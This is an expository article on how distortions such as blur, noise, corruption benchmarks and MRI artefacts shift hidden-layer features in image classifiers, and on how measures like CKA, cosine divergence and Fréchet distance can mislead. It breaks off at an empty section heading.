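# How hidden-layer features shift when a classifier's input is distorted

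## Classifiers, hidden layers and distorted inputs

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "Persian cat" or "toy poodle". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training on labelled examples. They do well on pictures that resemble the training set, but their accuracy can fall steeply when a picture is blurry, noisy or badly compressed, even if a person can still easily name the object. The hidden layers lie between the picture and the answer, so a distortion can change the answer only by changing the numbers in those layers. Researchers call this change, across a whole set of pictures, a feature shift. They measure it to find out why distorted pictures are misclassified and whether the errors could be predicted or undone.

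### From picture to answer

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$\phi(w^\top x + b)$$

A common choice of $\phi$ replaces negative sums with zero. The output of $\phi$ is the unit's *activation* for that input. In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the whole image, so each filter produces a map of activations, or channel. A *feature* is an activation, a channel or a direction in a hidden layer, treated as something the network has computed about the input, such as the presence of fur or of an edge at some angle.

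Write the hidden layers as functions $f_1$ to $f_L$. Each takes the output of the one before it, and the last produces the *embedding*

$$h(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\cdots f_1(x)))$$

A layer's activations for one input are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in the layer's *latent space*, a space with one dimension per unit. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012 that researchers still use for comparison, has 4,096 units in its last hidden layer, so every picture becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

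The final step is linear. The *classification head* holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes one score, the logit:

$$z_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

The answer is the class with the highest logit. (Networks usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which does not alter their order.) If the true class is $y$, the *margin* is its lead over the best rival:

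$$m(x, y) = z_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} z_c(x)$$

A negative margin is a misclassification.

Because the head is linear, the effect of a distortion on the margin follows exactly from what happens to the embedding. Let $x'$ be the distorted version of $x$, and let $\Delta = h(x') - h(x)$. The true class's lead over a rival $c$ then changes by $(w_y - w_c)^\top \Delta$, and the rival overtakes it when

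$$(w_c - w_y)^\top \Delta > z_y(x) - z_c(x)$$

So whether $\Delta$ changes the prediction depends on its direction as well as its length. For example, a two-class head with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases gives logits of 3 and 1 for a clean embedding (3, 1). If the embedding belongs to the first class, the margin is 2. A change of (5, 5) is more than twice as long as the embedding but leaves the margin at 2. A change of (−1.5, 1) is about a quarter as long as (5, 5), but it changes the logits to 1.5 and 2, so the head wrongly predicts the second class.

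### One input and many

The *displacement* vector $\Delta$ is the difference between one input's activations before and after distortion. It can be computed in any hidden layer, but this requires both the clean picture and its distorted copy.

A feature shift is a change in the distribution of activations over a whole set of inputs. It can be measured without clean and distorted versions of the same picture, for example by comparing a thousand photographs from a sunny week with a thousand others from a foggy one. Individual pictures can also move in latent space without causing a feature shift. If a distortion made two pictures trade places, both displacements might be large, but the set of points would be the same as before. Evidence about displacements is therefore not automatically evidence about feature shift, or the reverse. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argued in *Improving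 robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that corruption largely shows up as a change in the mean and variance of a network's activations. That claim is about distributions and leaves open how any particular picture moved.

### Kinds of distortion

A *distortion* is any change to the input that leaves its correct label unchanged. Corruptions are ordinary distortions, such as sensor noise, poor focus, fog or compression, that do not depend on the model. Geometric changes (rotation, translation, scaling, cropping) move or remove pixels. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small distortion computed from the model to change its output.

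The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could alter the prediction arbitrarily. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes the search for such a change $\delta$ as an optimisation problem, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is:

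$$\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps the perturbation small. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ may be, for example, the Euclidean length ($p = 2$) or the largest change to any one pixel value ($p = \infty$). Modas notes that the norm is only a proxy for what people can see, since visibility is subjective.

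In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish robustness to corruption from robustness to attack. They define corruption robustness as an average, the expected accuracy over corruptions weighted by how often they occur, and adversarial robustness as a minimum, the accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small budget. Unlike noise, which isn't directed at any class, an attack can be chosen to shift the hidden-layer features from the true class towards a rival, so a small shift may be enough to change the prediction.

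Norms are a poor measure of how much a rotation or translation alters an image, because shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel changes almost every pixel value but hardly changes what a viewer sees. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) that state-of-the-art classifiers were vulnerable to both. They also found that methods that follow the loss gradient, the standard tool for norm-bounded attacks, could not reliably find the worst rotation or translation.

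### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most work on corruption uses two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich released together, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for validation. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images, each at five levels of *severity*, giving 75 corrupted versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Both benchmarks are only for testing, and the network under test should not have been trained on the corruptions. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage, which matters when measuring displacements.

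Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet. Let $E_{s,k}^f$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $k$ at severity $s$. The corruption error and its average over the 15 types, the mean corruption error (mCE), are

$$\mathrm{CE}_k^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,k}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,k}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_k^f$$

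AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. The table gives AlexNet's error for each corruption, averaged over the severities, beside the corruption error of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that appears in much of the later literature.

| Family | Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 |
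| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 |
| Blur | Frosted glass | 82.6 | 89 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic stretching | 64.6 | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 |
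| Digital | JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 |

The normalised scores in the right-hand column measure progress since AlexNet, so they are a poor guide to how much damage a corruption does. ResNet-50 has a higher corruption error for elastic stretching than for Gaussian noise, but multiplying each score by AlexNet's error rate for that corruption shows that ResNet-50 misclassifies about 55% of the stretched images and 71% of the noisy ones.

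ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, which Schneider and colleagues equate to an average accuracy of 39.2% on corrupted images. Its accuracy on clean images is 76.1%. Part of its lead over AlexNet comes from making fewer mistakes on clean images. To remove this effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error from every term in the sums before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this relative mCE because its accuracy falls slightly further under corruption than AlexNet's does. They concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

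*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. A companion set, ImageNet-P, includes some of these distortions in short sequences where an image slides, rotates, tilts or changes scale in small steps. It measures how often the classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the answer changed in 15.6% of adjacent frame pairs in the scaling sequences. ImageNet-C also samples a continuous range of severity at only five fixed levels, and *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that incomplete coverage of the range can bias estimates of robustness.

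A more serious problem with ImageNet-C is its age. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant to test networks on corruptions absent from their training data, but large collections of pictures from the web are full of blur and JPEG artefacts. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed that ImageNet-C scores have levelled off for models trained on web-scale data. They built a replacement from six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of other pictures and a checkerboard of altered brightness. A small feature shift in a web-trained model under ordinary blur may mean only that its training data contained blur.

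### Covariate shift, and where it stops

The usual formal description of all this is *covariate shift*. Let $p_s$ be the distribution that supplied the training data (the source) and $p_t$ the one the classifier meets in use (the target). There is covariate shift when

$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x) \quad \text{but} \quad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$$

The inputs have changed while the label for a given input stays the same. This definition concerns the inputs. A feature shift is the resulting change in a hidden layer's features, so a network insensitive to fog would have no feature shift when fog is added.

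The second condition is an assumption, and strong distortions break it. With enough blur, photographs of a poodle and a Persian cat look nearly the same. The correct label for the blurred image is then uncertain, even though it was clear for each original, and no classifier can recover the difference, however good its hidden layers are. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from negligible to pulverising, so some errors at severity 5 may come from information missing in the image rather than from a fault in the network.

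*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that a vision system's answer should stay the same when an image changes within a "human-tolerated range". The paper estimated this range through experiments with 2,000 participants, who had to recognise cars under eight kinds of transformation.

Li and colleagues instead took a large model that had done badly on LAION-C and trained it further on images with the same distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures broken into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. Most of the information had evidently survived the distortions, but the original model had failed to use it. The remaining errors don't show that the rest was lost, since they could also come from imperfect training. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model relied on cues no person would use.

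Cropping breaks the assumption differently, because it can remove the object. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 random crops from each validation image using the standard training recipe, which allows crops as small as 8% of the picture. Of these crops, 8% did not overlap the labelled object. A crop from a photograph labelled "ox" may show only the barn behind it, in which case "barn" is a correct prediction.

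### Why researchers looked past accuracy

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so a distortion that halves every margin without reversing any does not change accuracy. When margins do reverse, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) report an example from vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Shifting the pictures slightly turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, a net loss of 76 right answers from more than 1,300 changes. The models also frequently kept an answer while their internal activations changed a lot.

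Dodge and Karam (2016) ran the first large test of deep networks on distorted photographs in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. They tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. Average accuracy was below 20% at a noise level where people could still easily recognize the pictures. To find out why, they examined the filter outputs of one network, VGG-16, for a picture of a Persian cat. Blur hardly changed the outputs of the first convolutional layer but changed those of the last considerably, so they inferred that small early changes grow in later layers. One picture is weak evidence for a general claim, but it raised the question of how distortion affects hidden layers.

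A year later Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found that as the signal weakened, networks lost accuracy faster than people did and confused different classes than people did. (The accuracy gap has since closed in many conditions, and on LAION-C the best models match or beat the best human observers.) Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, returned to studying hidden layers. In their tests, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.9% on clean images to 2.6% under the strongest blur and 0.9% under the strongest noise. They plotted its 4,096-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions for 11 well-separated classes. Clean images formed compact clusters, but the clusters widened and overlapped as the distortion became more severe. They then asked whether a few filters caused most of the loss in accuracy.

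Internal measurements can also be misleading. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) reports on a ResNet-18 that identifies pet breeds and whose accuracy drops from 87.6% to 25.9% under the strongest blur. The network's net response to background edits was more than 50% larger under that blur than on clean images. Yet the changes caused by the edits cancelled one another more completely relative to their size, which could make the network seem more stable.

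## How change in hidden activations is measured

Measures of change in a hidden layer can be paired or unpaired, depending on the data they require. Paired measures, such as the distance an activation vector moves, require each clean input and its distorted copy. Unpaired measures compare two sets of activations without matching individual inputs. Every measure discards some information about the activations, and sometimes that information would change the conclusion.

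A small example with a two-dimensional embedding and two classes lets the reader check each measure by hand. Inputs of class A map to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and inputs of class B to (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), with equally many at each point. The classification head has weight vectors $w_A = (\tfrac12, 0)$ and $w_B = (-\tfrac12, 0)$ and no biases, so A's logit minus B's equals the first coordinate. The head therefore predicts A if the first coordinate is positive and B if it is negative. It classifies every clean input correctly, with a margin of 3.

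Now suppose that four distortions each do one simple thing to all the embeddings:

- The upward shift adds (0, 4).
- The sideways shift adds (4, 0).
- The shrinkage halves both coordinates.
- The reflection reverses the sign of the first coordinate.

Accuracy stays at 100% under the upward shift and the shrinkage. The sideways shift moves class B across the boundary to (1, 1) and (1, −1), so accuracy drops to 50%. The reflection swaps the two classes, so accuracy drops to 0%.

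### When a displacement changes the answer

A rival class $c$ overtakes the true class $y$ when $(w_c - w_y)^\top \Delta$ exceeds the gap between their logits. Dividing both quantities by the length of $w_c - w_y$ gives this condition a geometric form. Let $u_c$ be the vector of length 1 that points from the embedding straight towards the boundary where the two logits are equal. The rival wins when

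$$u_c^\top \Delta > r_c(x), \qquad u_c = \frac{w_c - w_y}{\|w_c - w_y\|}, \qquad r_c(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_c(x)}{\|w_y - w_c\|}$$

Here $r_c(x)$ is the distance from the embedding to that boundary. The answer changes if the condition holds for at least one rival.

A displacement shorter than the smallest $r_c(x)$ cannot change the classifier's answer, whatever its direction, because no component of a vector is longer than the vector itself. In the example, every embedding starts 3 units from the boundary. The shrinkage moves each one by about 1.58 units, so it cannot change any answer. A displacement of more than 3 units can change the answer, depending on its direction. The upward shift is 4 units long but runs parallel to the boundary, so all margins stay at 3. The sideways shift is also 4 units long, but it raises the margin of class A to 7 and lowers that of class B to −1.

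In real networks, an embedding can move any distance in many directions without changing any margin. With $K$ classes, the differences between weight vectors span at most $K - 1$ dimensions. AlexNet has 1,000 classes and a 4,096-dimensional embedding, so at least 3,097 dimensions have no effect on the margins. Movement in those dimensions can easily dominate a measure that weights all directions equally.

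The condition is exact only for the embedding. Every earlier hidden layer feeds into nonlinear layers that can shrink, magnify or turn a displacement, so no fixed set of directions in those earlier layers determines the answer.

### Length, angle and ratio

The simplest paired measure is the Euclidean length of the displacement. Write $a(x)$ for a layer's activations. The length and its relative version are

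$$\|a(x') - a(x)\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|}{\|a(x)\|}$$

Plain length depends on the scale of the layer's activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but makes every displacement in that layer ten times as long. Relative displacement removes this effect, so it is better for comparing layers or networks. Neither measure accounts for the direction of the boundary, so both give the upward and the sideways shift the same value.

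Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the plain length of the displacement for satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 frozen encoders, pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed while a new linear head is trained on the task, under synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Across 15 of the encoders, an average of 9.9% of test images had a displacement above the median and a wrong answer with confidence above 90%, so a long displacement doesn't reliably come with low confidence.

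Cosine divergence ignores length and measures the angle between the clean and the distorted activation vectors:

$$1 - \frac{a(x)^\top a(x')}{\|a(x)\|\,\|a(x')\|}$$

Cosine distance runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite direction). The shrinkage in the example scores 0, although it halves every margin and brings each input closer to being misclassified.

Cosine divergence also depends on where the origin lies. Suppose we add (100, 0) to all embeddings in the example, both clean and distorted, and adjust the head's biases so that its answers stay the same. The cosine divergence of the reflection then falls from 1.8 to less than one millionth, although the head still misclassifies every distorted input. A large component shared by all activation vectors reduces cosine divergence in any latent space, so equal divergences in two networks need not mean that their activations changed equally.

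In language models, a larger divergence can accompany a smaller loss of accuracy. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) gave two models school arithmetic problems with three kinds of typing error and compared the averaged activations for clean and misspelt text. In the last layer, the divergence was between 0.066 and 0.105 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.016 and 0.023 for Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3-8B kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, against 60–72% for Phi-3.5. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and the problem with the origin makes the size of the gap in divergence hard to interpret.

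A last measure for single inputs relates the change in the features to the change in the picture:

$$\frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, call this ratio the local Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs, so the value for one pair is only a lower bound on it. They compute the ratio for individual features, average it over many images, and count a feature as robust to a corruption if the average is below a chosen threshold. They say this definition is independent of any effect on predictions, and they treat the link to accuracy as a separate empirical question.

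Dividing the change in features by the change in pixels can mislead when comparing different corruptions. If fog changes the pixels by 40 units and noise changes them by 10, and both move the features by 4, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.4. The network then looks four times as sensitive to noise, even though the features moved equally far. The problem is worse for translations, because pixel differences greatly overstate their size. The ratio is therefore safest for comparing features or layers under the same corruption.

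### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares how a set of inputs is arranged before and after distortion, without regard to where the arrangement lies. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made it a standard tool for comparing neural networks. To compute the linear version:

1. Stack the clean activations of $N$ inputs as the rows of a matrix and subtract each column's mean, which gives $X$. Do the same for the distorted copies, in the same order, which gives $Y$.
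2. Take the inner product of every pair of rows. This yields two $N \times N$ tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$.
3. Treat the tables as two long vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them.

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F \, \|L\|_F} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and it falls towards 0 as they become less similar.

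Several kinds of change leave it at exactly 1. Subtracting the means removes any translation of the whole set, while preserving what *Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls the complete centred inner-product geometry. Uniform scaling multiplies every entry of a table by the same number, and rotations and reflections do not affect inner products at all. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) writes these last two properties as

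$$\mathrm{CKA}(cX, Y) = \mathrm{CKA}(X, Y), \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(XQ, Y) = \mathrm{CKA}(X, Y)$$

for any number $c \neq 0$ and any orthogonal matrix $Q$.

All four distortions in the example are of these kinds. The clean point (3, 1) has inner products of 10, 8, −8 and −10 with the four points, including itself. The reflection leaves these unchanged, and the shrinkage divides them all by 4, giving 2.5, 2, −2 and −2.5. Subtracting the means removes both shifts. CKA is therefore 1 for all four distortions, while accuracy ranges from 0% to 100%.

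These properties made sense for the original purpose of comparing networks that start from different random weights. Such networks have no axes in common, so a useful comparison has to disregard rotation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA matched the corresponding layers of such networks where several earlier scores failed. A clean picture and its distorted version, however, pass through the same network to the same head, whose weight vectors do not rotate with the embeddings.

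CKA can also fall after a harmless change. Multiplying the second coordinate in the example by six has no effect on the head's answers, but it lowers CKA to 0.35. Noise in irrelevant directions also lowers CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that, under strong noise, CKA between otherwise identical representations is at most of order $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $P$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the number of dimensions that the noise-free representation occupies.

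Directions with little variance barely affect CKA. If a distortion sets the second coordinate to zero, CKA is still 0.99. Losing that coordinate is harmless here, but a head that used only the second coordinate would lose all its information about the input.

The score also needs many inputs to be reliable. When activations have far more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so any two tables of inner products look alike and even unrelated activations can score close to 1. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most variants of CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet pictures, but a variant that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. Corrected estimators reduce this upward bias, and Lehmann and colleagues used one.

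In the satellite study, high CKA came without any benefit. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a mean CKA of about 0.82 between their embeddings of clean and corrupted images, against 0.61 for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. The first group was no more accurate under corruption, and it was more overconfident. The groups had only eight and seven encoders, which also differed in architecture and size, and the analysis used a single random seed. These results can't establish that stable geometry causes overconfidence, but they do show that a high CKA score shouldn't be taken as evidence of robustness.

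### Comparing whole sets

The most common unpaired measure is the Fréchet distance, which summarises each set of activations by its mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, computed it on the activations of a classifier's penultimate layer, with the training set as the reference, in an attempt to estimate accuracy without labels. Its square is

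$$\|\mu - \mu'\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma \Sigma')^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term of the Fréchet distance measures how far the centre of the set has moved, and the second measures how its spread has changed. If both sets are Gaussian, the Fréchet distance equals the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

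In the example, the clean mean is (0, 0), and the variances along the two axes are 9 and 1. Each shift moves the mean by 4 and leaves the variances unchanged, so the squared distance is 16. Shrinkage halves the standard deviations from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, so the squared distance is $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$. After the reflection, the same four positions hold the same numbers of points, so the distance is 0 even though every answer is wrong. No unpaired measure that works without labels can detect the reflection, because it changes only which input produces which point.

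The Fréchet distance also compares only the means and covariances of two sets of activations, so it can miss differences in shape. For example, one broad cloud can have the same mean and covariance as two tight clusters. Deng and Zheng mention the maximum mean discrepancy as an alternative. It compares the averages of many functions of the activations and, with a suitable choice of functions, responds to any difference in distribution.

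The measured distance also depends on sample size. A covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, and errors in those estimates increase the distance. Two random halves of one clean set will be some distance apart, and that distance, rather than zero, is the baseline for measuring a shift.

Another approach is to train a second classifier, called a domain discriminator, to tell clean activations from distorted ones. If it scores 50% on new activations, half clean and half distorted, it has found no difference. The result depends on how flexible the discriminator is. One that draws a single straight line gets at most 75% on either the sideways shift or the shrinkage, while a more flexible one reaches 100% on both.

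A discriminator's accuracy stops rising once it separates the two sets of activations, so a shift of 4 and a shift of 400 can give the same accuracy. A tiny difference is enough to separate the sets if it is consistent. On ImageNet-C, for example, a discriminator might respond to the files' light JPEG compression rather than to the corruption under study.

Effective rank answers a narrower question, namely over how many directions a set of activations spreads. Researchers compute it for each set separately and compare the results. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along the $k$-th principal direction of the centred activations, and $\sigma_k$ the corresponding singular value, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. Two common versions are the participation ratio and RankMe:

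$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}, \qquad \mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \quad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If $n$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio and RankMe both equal $n$. Otherwise they can differ considerably. With variances of 9 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.22 and RankMe is 1.75, since the participation ratio gives more weight to the largest variances. None of the four distortions changes either value. Both versions of effective rank do detect collapse, falling to 1 when the second coordinate is set to zero, a change that barely affected CKA.

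The table gives the values for the example, with the paired measures first and the unpaired ones after. The cosine divergence is an average over the four points, and the discriminator is the best possible one.

| Measure | Upward shift | Sideways shift | Shrinkage | Reflection | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 | Changes in margin that don't reverse its sign |
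| Margin | 3 | 7 (A), −1 (B) | 1.5 | −3 | Movement parallel to the boundary |
| Euclidean displacement | 4 | 4 | 1.58 | 6 | Direction relative to the boundary |
| Relative displacement | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.5 | 1.90 | Direction relative to the boundary |
| Cosine divergence | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.8 | Changes in length |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Common shifts, uniform scaling, rotation, reflection |
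| Squared Fréchet distance | 16 | 16 | 2.5 | 0 | Which input went where; shape beyond mean and covariance |
| Discriminator accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | Which input went where; size of a shift once the sets separate |
| Participation ratio (clean: 1.22) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | Any change that preserves the relative spread across directions |

The table omits the local Lipschitz ratio because the example has no pixels from which to measure the change in input. The ratio ranks distortions in the same order as Euclidean displacement when they all change the input by the same amount.

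### MRI artefacts in frozen encoders

*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) combines CKA with effective rank in a study of brain scans. It uses five frozen, publicly available encoders for three-dimensional medical images, which differ in architecture, training method and training data. 3DINO was trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR on tens of thousands of brain scans each, BrainFM on about 7,800 real brain images plus synthetic ones, and NeuroVFM on 5.24 million clinical volumes.

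The scans came from 95 patients with brain tumours at six centres in Nigeria, with four types of MRI image per patient. Mielcarz and colleagues applied seven simulated artefacts at five settings each to the 380 clean volumes, producing 13,300 corrupted ones. They applied some artefacts to the image itself and others to its frequency representation, or k-space, the form in which a scanner records data. The settings, chosen by eye, range from subtle to pronounced but leave the anatomy recognisable.

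The study computed linear CKA between clean and corrupted embeddings, as well as RankMe, for every combination of encoder, image type, artefact and setting. The table summarises the CKA results for one image type, T1. The other three showed broadly similar trends.

| Artefact | Simulation | Effect on CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Boosts two frequencies, which puts stripes across the image | Substantial fall in every encoder except 3DINO |
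| Ghosting | Weakens every third line of k-space, which produces displaced copies | Strong fall in BrainFM and BrainIAC, little in the others |
| Gibbs ringing | Cuts off high frequencies, which produces ripples at edges | Strong fall in BrainFM and BrainIAC, little in the others |
| Bias field | Darkens the image away from its centre | Most consistent decline with severity across encoders |
| Rician noise | Adds scanner noise, which also brightens dark areas | Strong fall in BrainIAC and BrainFM, smaller in 3DINO and NeuroVFM |
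| Gaussian blur | Smooths the volume | Gradual fall, mainly in BrainIAC and BrainFM |
| Gamma contrast | Raises intensities to a power between 0.4 and 2 | Larger fall the further the power is from 1 |

3DINO was the most stable encoder overall. BrainIAC was the least stable, and its CKA approached zero under k-space artefacts, so training specifically on brain scans did not guarantee stability. Nor did a large training set, since NeuroVFM had by far the largest but reacted strongly to spikes. The five encoders differ in so many ways that the study cannot show which difference mattered.

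Under blur, bias field, spikes and ghosting, CKA often fell substantially, while RankMe, which estimates effective rank, stayed nearly constant. Mielcarz and colleagues conclude that the artefacts rearrange the patients' representations in latent space without reducing the number of dimensions they occupy.

If only the inputs at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) trade places in the four-point example, half of the classifier's answers are wrong. The set of points is unchanged, so effective rank stays the same and the Fréchet distance is 0. But the relations between the inputs are quite different, and CKA drops to 0.01.

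The small number of patients weakens both measures. After centring, 95 embeddings span at most 94 dimensions, whereas the encoders' latent spaces have between 512 and 2,048. RankMe could therefore miss a collapse that still left about 94 directions in use. Mielcarz and colleagues give the uncorrected formula for CKA, which tends to produce scores that are too high on small samples. This bias could inflate the scores of the encoders that seem stable, though it cannot explain BrainIAC's very low values.

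The study did not measure the accuracy of any classifier on these embeddings, so it does not show whether the rearrangement would cause errors. As a rough substitute, Mielcarz and colleagues ran a separate network, TumorSynth, which outlines brain tissues and tumours, and compared its output on clean and corrupted scans using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two outlines coincide. Ghosting affected TumorSynth the most, with mean Dice falling from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, yet it had little effect on the embeddings of three of the five encoders. Spikes greatly changed the embeddings of most encoders but affected TumorSynth only moderately. TumorSynth doesn't use the encoders' embeddings, so the mismatch is better evidence of differences between networks than of whether CKA predicts errors.

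### Two-dimensional plots

Many papers illustrate feature shift with a scatter plot, using t-SNE or UMAP to reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. Both methods are designed to keep close neighbours together. UMAP, for example, builds a graph of each point's neighbours in the full space, then adjusts a two-dimensional layout to preserve that graph. Distances between groups that are far apart have little influence on the layout, so the gap between two groups in the plot is a poor guide to the real distance.

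No method of plotting activations in two dimensions can preserve all the distances between them, because a plane can hold at most three points at equal distances from one another, whereas a 4,096-dimensional space can hold 4,097. If a network places four class centroids equally far apart in latent space, any flat plot must show some pairs as closer than others. A linear projection errs in a known direction, since it can shorten distances but never lengthen them, whereas t-SNE and UMAP can do both.

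In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) argue that these methods also distort local neighbourhoods, depend on user-tuned settings, and make it hard to compare latent spaces. They mostly cite earlier work for this rather than measure the distortion. Their alternative, $k^*$, is computed in the full latent space and gives the position of the first member of another class in an input's list of nearest neighbours.

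Clusters that overlap in a plot, as Borkar and Karam's did under strong distortion, may still be separate in the full latent space. The loss of accuracy in the same tests is better evidence than the plots that the classes had become harder to tell apart.

Mielcarz and colleagues used UMAP more cautiously. They fitted it to clean and corrupted scans together, since two separate fits would have unrelated axes, and treated the plots only as qualitative support. NeuroVFM's embeddings formed distinct groups by artefact, even though its CKA was high for most artefacts. Both can happen if an artefact moves all scans in roughly the same direction. The corrupted scans then form a separate group, but CKA removes the shared movement before comparing the activations, as with the upward shift in the example. The plot can suggest such a movement, but measuring it requires the distance between the clean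 and corrupted centroids in all 768 dimensions of NeuroVFM's latent space.

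## How a distortion grows or fades from layer to layer

Each layer changes the displacement it receives from the layer before it. Many papers report that displacements grow through the network, so that a change too small to see in the image becomes large in the embedding. Several of these results depend on how displacement is measured, because the size of the clean activations and the number of units also change from layer to layer.

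### The product bound and a worked example

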